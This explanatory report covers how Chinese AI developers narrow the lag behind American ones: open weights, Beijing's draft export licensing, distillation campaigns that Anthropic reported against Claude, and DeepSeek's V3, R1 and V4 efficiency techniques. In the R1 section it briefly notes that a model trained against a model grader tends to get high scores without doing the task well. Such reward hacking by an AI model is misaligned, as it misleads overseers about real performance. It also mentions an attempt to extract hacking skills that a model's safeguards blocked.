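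Thinking Machines also trained Inkling partly on data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company used this data early in post-training, the stage after pre-training. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, according to the AI writer Raschka.

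The company still needed a large training run despite the borrowing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the company trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, with 41 billion parameters active at a time. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half the compute used for the largest Chinese models. Even so, the company said Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* reported that the company plans to produce all the post-training data for its next model itself.

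### Spillovers run both ways

A published method doesn't necessarily narrow the gap if both sides adopt it. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's training compute and both adopt a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency. Each side's effective compute doubles, so the leader still has ten times as much. Epoch AI uses this as its main test of whether a source of efficiency can help companies with less compute catch up.

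A paper can still narrow the gap if it reveals something the leader already knew and the follower didn't, because only the follower gains from it. So the number of papers matters less than whether the leading companies publish methods they already use.

The leading American AI companies used to publish a lot of their research. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and in 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more compute, data and parameters. The companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its architecture and the details of its training data. American companies still publish research, but a rival can no longer count on a paper that explains how the newest model works.

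American open weights have also fallen behind. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in an essay that open-source AI was the way forward. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed and offer open versions "eventually". The best open-weight models from other American companies are much weaker than the best Chinese models. In November Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That score would make Inkling 2 Small the strongest open-weight model from outside China once the company published the weights, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026).

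Chinese developers share many of their methods and models. DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Chinese models also overtook American ones in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to 董 in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*. OpenRouter's figures overstate the shift, because most people who use Anthropic's models don't go through it.

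Knowledge from open-weight models now flows mainly from China to the United States, but this probably adds little to the American lead. Inkling came from a start-up well behind the frontier, and OpenAI or Anthropic would gain less from a Chinese model weaker than their own. They can still adopt its best ideas, and Epoch AI points out that large AI companies continue to follow the academic literature.

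Researchers also carry knowledge in both directions. Some leave OpenAI for companies with less compute, such as the French developer Mistral, while others move from universities into the big laboratories. Epoch AI doubts that all these spillovers together could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2–3%. Market value is a poor measure of model capability, so the stronger reason for doubt is that both sides can copy from each other.

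### Beijing's possible limits on model exports

China may share less of its most advanced AI with other countries. In summer 2026 its commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) summarises the reports. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026).

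On 16 October the ministry published a draft that was milder than a ban on open models. It would require an export licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

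According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold as of 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold. More will soon pass it, as Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The top-ten condition could also cover many smaller models, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

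The rules would make generous exceptions, exempting technology that is already public and giving automatic licences to companies that release models openly, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid interfaces. In the meantime, companies must register such exports. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

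Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* asks whether the licences will be little more than paperwork or a new means of control over open models. The answer wasn't clear by late November. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the registration rule was in force, but the scope of both the rule and the planned controls remained unsettled.

Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. That may be an early effect of the draft, but Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others. The draft also gives companies a reason to publish large models quickly because, as ChinaTalk points out, a model published before the rules take effect is beyond their reach.

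If Beijing did keep the best weights at home, American start-ups would lose free teacher models and designs. Chinese companies might lose them too, since they also learn from each other's open releases. A domestic sharing scheme could prevent that loss in China, but the draft is about exports.

### What a halt would change

A complete halt by the leader would make slow copying more useful, because a copy would no longer be partly out of date by the time its training run ended. Followers would also have time to reproduce advances they had only seen in American products.

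Old papers would probably add little, because Chinese developers have had years to read them. Most of the gain would come from the newest advances, and American companies explain those least.

During a pause, fewer new advances would become public. American developers would stop showing what larger models can do, so rivals would lose hints about which research to pursue. How much other work remained public would depend on the terms of the pause. A ban on large training runs would still let universities publish work on small models. If only American companies stopped, Chinese companies would keep learning from each other's open releases.

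Both countries would still have access to new public research, but a ceiling on training could make it more useful to the follower. A company already at the ceiling could use a better method to make its models cheaper, but not more capable than the rules allowed. A company below the ceiling could use the same method to catch up, if it had enough chips.

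## Training on the leader's outputs

American companies explain little about how they build their newest models, but they sell access to them, so rivals can distil them by training their own models on the outputs. Estimates of how much Chinese developers gain from distillation range from very little to about half a year of progress.

### From prompts to a trained model

A developer who distils a rival's model usually works in four steps:

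1. It collects prompts, such as mathematics problems, faulty programs or requests from its own customers.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. Where it can see the teacher's reasoning it saves that too, because the steps show how to reach an answer. It can discard wrong answers by running the code or comparing them with known solutions.
3. It fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict the saved answers token by token.
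4. It puts the student through reinforcement learning.

The teacher can also help with the last step by grading the student's attempts or writing new tasks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had the company's model Claude score answers against a marking scheme, and distillers sometimes wanted tens of thousands of new tasks more than they wanted answers.

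Textbook distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, uses the teacher's token probabilities instead of its finished text. If *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for a token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the student's, training reduces these quantities at each position:

textbook distillation: −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*), summed over all tokens *v*

training on text alone: −log *q*(the token the teacher wrote)

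Suppose the teacher model assigns a 60% probability to "rises" as the next word and 35% to "grows". The textbook method trains the student on both probabilities at once. Saved text contains only one of the two words, so the student needs many similar examples to learn that the other was also likely. Averaged over enough samples from the teacher, the training signal from text matches the signal from the probabilities. A rival that sees only text can therefore make up for some of the missing information by collecting more text, which helps explain why distillers want millions of answers.

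Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs can't replace reinforcement learning, as Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, stresses in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Reinforcement learning has to use the student's own attempts, because the student makes mistakes that the teacher wouldn't and has to learn to recover from them. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing used in reinforcement learning.

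Training on copied solutions makes a model's later practice more productive. Suppose a model succeeds on hard tasks once in a thousand attempts. If it tries each task 16 times, it succeeds at least once on only 1.6% of the tasks and learns almost nothing from the others. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten, it succeeds at least once on about 81% of the tasks.

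### What DeepSeek measured with R1

The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions written by R1. It did not apply reinforcement learning afterwards, so the models' scores show the effect of imitation alone.

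| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

AIME is a hard American school mathematics competition. MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

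All four students were trained on the same examples, but the smallest performed far worse than the others. It retained most of the teacher's performance on MATH-500 but less than half on AIME, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A student can copy a way of working through a problem, but using it requires enough knowledge and capacity, which come largely from pre-training. The comparison of sizes is imperfect because the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics.

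DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA after a long run of reinforcement learning without R1's examples, and 72.6% and 62.1% after distillation from R1. For a model of that size, training on a much stronger model's outputs worked better than reinforcement learning alone, at least with the compute DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning.

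Hindustan Times reports that one small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after the model was trained on 800,000 examples.

These gains are large, but they don't carry over directly to the contest between China and the United States. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as its largest Qwen student. Kimi K3 is a huge model only months behind the American models that its developer might copy, so it has much less to learn from them than a small Qwen model had from R1. DeepSeek also owned R1 and could save all of its reasoning, while American companies now try to hide their own models' reasoning.

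### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave much larger counts for five companies, totaling about 190 million.

| Company | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
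|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 million | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |

The September totals cover three months for Alibaba and two weeks for DeepSeek. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek almost 0.9 million, so their daily rates were closer than their totals. The count for Alibaba had also risen quickly from the 28 million exchanges Anthropic alleged in June (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

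The exchange totals mix imitation with ordinary research help, which would also be useful to a follower but isn't really distillation. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected, and also had Claude judge answers and filter data. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and work on model design. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' live requests to Claude and trained on the replies, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

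All these counts come from Anthropic, which identified the companies from its own records and sometimes from information other firms supplied. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter controls on chip sales to China. Others have made the same general charge. In a February memo to a committee of Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

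The accused companies have said little publicly about the details. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September report. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

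Chinese academics have mostly disputed how Americans describe the practice. A memo from Fudan University (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted technique and argues that Washington wants to keep AI access and competition in line with American interests. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, by Xiao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also answers the accusations. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself but objects to copying without permission. American companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the activity they had found a breach of their terms of service.

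None of these accounts shows how much better the Chinese models became. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not precisely quantify them. In September Anthropic said that its own experiments had produced significant improvements in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it published no scores from those experiments.

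The strengths of Chinese models provide some indirect evidence that training on the leader's outputs helps. ChinaTalk points out that MiniMax's campaign concentrated on agentic coding and Alibaba's on software engineering and long tasks, and that Chinese models are closest to American ones in that kind of work. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it did well on agentic and web coding tests and much worse on hard mathematics and hacking. But many customers pay for coding, so Chinese companies would have concentrated on it anyway.

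### Turning distillation into months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation shortens China's lag. ChinaTalk calls this the best work on the question so far and summarises its method. IFP starts from an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in AI compute. It concludes from the past relation between compute and capability that this advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments to estimate that distillation shortens that lag by about 6.5 months.

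These figures fit together if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

Recovering 6.5 months of the lag is equivalent to two doublings of compute, so on this reading distillation helps a Chinese developer as much as having four times the compute. It cuts the effective compute ratio from 16 to 4 and the expected lag from 13 months to 6.5.

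That result is close to the lag that analysts measure, which is encouraging but not independent proof. Chinese companies also read American papers, use each other's open weights and put a larger share of their chips into their leading models. Each of these could help narrow the gap between the predicted lag of 13 months and the measured six or seven, and so account for some of the months that IFP credits to distillation.

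The estimate is also sensitive to its starting figures. The table below subtracts a measured lag from the lag that compute alone would predict and attributes the whole difference to distillation, so if the other figures are right, the result is close to the maximum effect of distillation.

| Starting figures | Lag expected from compute | Actual lag | Months left for distillation | Equivalent in compute |
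|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 | 4 times |
| Ratio of 10 to 1, as Heim estimated in 2025 | 10.8 months | 6.5 months | 4.3 | 2.5 times |
| Ratio of 16 to 1, with a longer true lag | 13 months | 9 months | 4 | 2.3 times |

The nine-month figure in the last row comes from ChinaTalk, which adds two months to Epoch AI's average of seven because American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese ones do. It is also unclear what the ratio of 16 compares. ChinaTalk applies it to leading companies, including the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, while 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* applies it to countries. The calculation needs to compare the compute that each side puts into developing its best models, which neither source quite does.

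The data on distillation itself are the weakest. ChinaTalk describes this evidence as useful but scarce. The R1 experiments trained small models on the outputs of a far stronger one, and IFP has to extend the result to huge models that are only months behind the model they learn from. It also has to convert gains on a few tests into an amount of compute. The estimate needs a comparison of two frontier-sized models that differ only in whether they were trained on a rival's outputs, and no published experiment has made one.

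Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that without distillation a gap of three to six months could almost double. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of learning from the leader are together worth a bit more than 6.5 months. Anthropic has argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, but that range doesn't separate out the effect of distillation.

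### Why some researchers expect a smaller effect

Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in Chinese post-training, or that anyone can easily express its effect as a number of months. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure negligible, but took the millions from Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated they contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. He thought training on that many tokens could noticeably improve a model.

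But having the data doesn't guarantee a better model. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict. Working out which answers to use, and when, is itself a research problem. Whatever the student copies, its developer still needs the chips and skill to run reinforcement learning at scale. Lambert says Chinese companies can clearly do this despite their shortage of chips.

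The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also says that a student model's final ability depends partly on its developer's own compute. The forum represents the leading American AI companies, so sceptics are not alone in making this point.

Another reason for doubt is that distillers have other ways to get data. American companies pay mathematicians, doctors, programmers and other experts to write worked solutions, and China has plenty of people who could do the same. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* describes distillation mainly as a quick remedy for a lack of data. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher says that shortages of chips and good data led some Chinese companies to copy Claude "just to be fast". If they lost access to Claude, they could still get similar data, but it would cost more and take longer.

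DeepSeek has also shown that a model can learn to reason without a teacher. Before R1, it trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1, though its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek started from a strong pre-trained model, whose training data may have included some internet text written by other AI models. Even so, the result suggests that examples from a teacher save compute and time but aren't necessary.

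Sokhansanj (2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*) wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models. The American think tank CNAS (2026) sees more urgency, arguing that each new generation of American models that Chinese developers distil brings lasting gains to the whole Chinese AI industry. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their strong models, so when one company copies an ability from Claude, the others can get it from those weights. Counting each company's exchanges with Claude separately would not capture this spread.

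When Lambert wrote in February, the known total was 16 million exchanges. September's 190 million would come to roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens if they were as long as he assumed. That figure overstates the training data, since many of the exchanges were for grading and cleaning, but the scale is clearly larger than the one he judged. His point about reinforcement learning still holds, because it doesn't depend on how much text a company collects.

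IFP estimates how much time distillation saves, while the sceptics mostly argue that Chinese companies could make progress without it. Both can be right, because a company may save several months by copying and still be able to do the same work more slowly by itself. A saving of four months seems more likely than six and a half, since the R1 results probably overstate the gain for a large model and other kinds of learning explain part of the small lag. The effect is probably largest in coding and the use of software tools.

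### The autumn 2026 countermeasures

American companies began making their outputs less useful for training. Anthropic now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning. Both companies run classifiers, programs that look for patterns typical of distillation. Anthropic can require customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and Hindustan Times reports that the company has begun to charge for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation.

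Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90–99% fall in the data distillers collect. The measures might cost Anthropic about 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk writes that OpenAI reported a test in which people tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%.

A cut of 90–99% could still leave a lot of exchanges. If it applied to the 190 million in the September report, between 1.9 million and 19 million would remain. The upper figure is more than the entire February disclosure, and the lower one is more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. The remaining exchanges would be less useful without the full reasoning. But Anthropic can only count distillation that it detects, so some of the fall may reflect companies that have become harder to spot. Anthropic also expects that people will find ways around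 the new measures.

Hiding the reasoning also protects some abilities better than others. For a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, the reasoning is nearly all there is to learn. In coding, the customer has to see the program the model writes and the tools it uses, since many of those tools run on the customer's computer. A rival can save the sequence of actions, test whether the finished program works and train on the successful cases. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model reconstructed plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

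There are early reports that the new defences are having an effect in China. DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with them in November, according to Tom's Hardware. But the US government had tightened its rules on rented chips at about the same time. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the defences and how much to the chip rules.

### Learning from a frozen teacher

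As long as American companies kept selling their existing models during a pause, Chinese developers could keep distilling them, but those models would no longer improve. Early in the pause, distillation would help Chinese developers as much as before. As their models got closer to the American ones, fewer of the American models' answers would be better than what the Chinese models could already produce, so training on each new batch of answers would help less.

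Distillers already care a lot about having the newest teacher model. While MiniMax was collecting answers in early 2026, Anthropic released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. During a complete halt, there would be no new model to switch to.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how long catching up would take. Suppose American capability stops rising and a Chinese developer's effective compute keeps growing at the old rate. If distillation continues to be worth four times the compute, the developer catches up after 6.5 months. Without distillation, it needs 13 months. The true figure would probably lie between the two even if the American models stayed on sale, because distillation helps less as the student model approaches the teacher model's level. A company short of chips may also increase its effective compute more slowly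 than this estimate assumes.

A student model can surpass its teacher. A developer can train the student on only the teacher's correct answers, then improve it further through reinforcement learning. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus within the company. A Chinese developer could pass a frozen American model in the same way, but it would have to make that further progress with its own compute and methods.

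The models Chinese companies can distil may also be weaker than the leader's best model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. The campaigns it described mostly targeted its Opus models. Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from the stronger Fable but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. If a halt began while the best American models were still private, distillation would bring Chinese developers up to the level of the models on sale, and they would have to close the rest of the gap by other means.

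## What DeepSeek's efficiency gains show

DeepSeek is the usual example of a Chinese company that made up for a shortage of chips with better methods. If other Chinese companies could do the same during a pause, America's advantage in computing power would matter less. DeepSeek's efficiency gains were real, but closer to the normal pace of improvement than the headlines of January 2025 suggested, and many built on American research.

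### How DeepSeek saves compute and memory

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's design in unusual detail. Three of the four main techniques below went into V3's design and pre-training, and the fourth reduced the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

| Technique | What it saves | What it builds on |
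|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Compute for each token | Google's earlier mixture-of-experts models |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory, mainly on long texts | The attention mechanism in Google's transformer |
| 8-bit training | Time for each calculation, and memory | Published work on low-precision training |
| GRPO | Memory and compute in reinforcement learning | OpenAI's method PPO |

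In an ordinary network, every parameter helps process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small routing function scores the experts, and the layer runs the eight highest-scoring ones plus a shared expert that processes every token. V3 therefore needs about one-eighteenth of the compute of an ordinary network of the same size. The reduction for a model of equal quality is smaller, because an ordinary network of that size would probably be better than V3.

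If the router in a mixture-of-experts model keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only the routing. After every training step, the bonus falls for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones.

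Multi-head latent attention reduces the working memory a model needs. To write the next token, a model compares the latest one with all the earlier ones. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. These lists, called the KV cache, grow with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. For each token, DeepSeek's method instead stores one short compressed list, from which the model can rebuild the keys and values of all the heads, plus a small key that records the token's position.

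ordinary attention: 2 × number of heads × numbers per head

latent attention: length of the compressed list + length of the position key

Ordinary attention with 128 heads stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each head, or 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed list of 512 numbers and a position key of 64, for a total of 576, less than 2% as many. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run, which also helps training because reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of long attempts.

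The third technique was to do most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 with 16-bit numbers, as Lockwood notes in *DeepSeek R1*. Halving the number of bits saves memory and in theory doubles the speed, but 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range. One very large value can force the program to shrink all the values around it until they lose precision. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that a very large value would affect only its own group.

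DeepSeek also found that its Nvidia H800 chips added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of almost 2% in one test. It fixed this by moving the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In the older method, PPO, a second network of about the same size as the main model predicts how well each attempt will turn out. Training then strengthens whatever did better than predicted. GRPO drops the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and the average score of the group takes the place of the prediction:

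advantage = (score of this answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO did much worse than GRPO at its default settings but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs less compute and less tuning.

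### What the $5.6 million paid for

By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, V3's pre-training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in less than two months on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with export rules. DeepSeek calculated the training cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

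| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The reported chip hours and FLOP are consistent with each other, though some people doubted them because V3 beat models that had used more compute. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that the chips would have run at about 23% of their theoretical peak. That is quite achievable, so a hidden larger cluster isn't needed to explain the figures. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better algorithms, since the Llama model lacked many of V3's design improvements.

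The $5.6 million covers only one successful training run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. It also leaves out failed attempts, salaries and the cost of buying chips and building a data centre. The small post-training cost is misleading too, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early R1 model, which DeepSeek had to train separately.

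DeepSeek hasn't published its total research spending. Epoch AI found that final training runs took 12% of research spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research compute behind V3 would have cost about $25 million to $45 million. This is only an illustration, since the two percentages cover a year of work on several models, but it shows why the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run shouldn't be compared with an American company's whole budget.

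### How R1 followed o1

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after the preview and, as Lockwood points out, only one month after the full version, which DeepSeek compared R1 to. DeepSeek must have had a working reasoning model even earlier, because it had already used one to train V3.

OpenAI had revealed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, but it kept its training method and the model's full reasoning secret, so DeepSeek had to work out the method itself. It found that simple rewards were enough. For R1-Zero, which it trained without worked examples, a program checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. DeepSeek avoided using another model as the grader because, in long training runs, the model being trained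 tends to find ways to get high scores without doing the task well.

DeepSeek started from the pre-trained V3 and gave it 32 questions at each training step, with 16 attempts at each question. After 10,400 steps, the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised paper (the first version gave 71.0%). Its answers also became much longer, with more checking and backtracking. To make R1's answers easier to read, DeepSeek then added a few thousand edited examples and further rounds of training.

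So DeepSeek copied OpenAI's goal but worked out most of the method independently, apart from any help from answers by OpenAI's models that were on web pages in V3's training data. DeepSeek said it had not added such answers on purpose.

The training DeepSeek added to V3 to make R1 took 147,000 H800 hours in total, or $294,000 at the same rental price. That sum excludes V3's own training and trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, for which DeepSeek used older A100 chips. Reviewers also can't easily check how many chips a company used, though ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated the publication of R1's costs in a peer-reviewed paper as a vindication of the company.

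Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total for R1 and about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, ten times as much. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that reinforcement learning added little compute. If so, nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from the underlying models, V3 and GPT-4o, rather than from the reasoning training.

R1's reasoning stage probably took even less compute than early estimates suggested. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives Epoch AI's figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. But the stage's 147,000 H800 hours would yield only about 8 × 10²³ FLOP at the chips' theoretical peak. At 23% of peak, the rate for V3, they would yield about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 6% of the compute used for V3's pre-training.

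This low cost helps explain why DeepSeek could follow so quickly. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's improvement over GPT-4o to a new method rather than to much more training compute. A company with few chips could therefore build the first version of that method. Later versions needed more compute. OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which came out only four months earlier, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that this figure almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage. R1 is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company can copy a new idea while it still takes little compute, but weaker evidence that it can keep up once the leader has scaled the idea up.

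### DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's optimiser

In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in a larger Pro version and a smaller Flash version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the parameter and token counts needed to estimate pre-training compute the same way as for V3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
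| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as V3, so efficiency was only part of the improvement. Flash is better evidence of efficiency because it used about a quarter less compute than V3, yet DeepSeek reports that after pre-training it beat V3.2, an updated V3, on most tests. With enough time to reason, it also matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests. It did worse than Pro on factual knowledge and on the hardest tasks involving tools.

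DeepSeek's most advertised savings for V4 apply to very long texts. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needed, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. Some layers merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and then use only the most relevant merged entries, while others compress the entries much more heavily and use all of them. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the resulting cache at about 2% of the size needed by an established design.

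These percentages measure savings in running a finished model, so they don't mean that V4 took 73% less compute to train. The savings are also smaller on short texts. They still reduce the compute needed to serve customers and to train a model on long tasks by reinforcement learning, both of which matter to a company with few chips.

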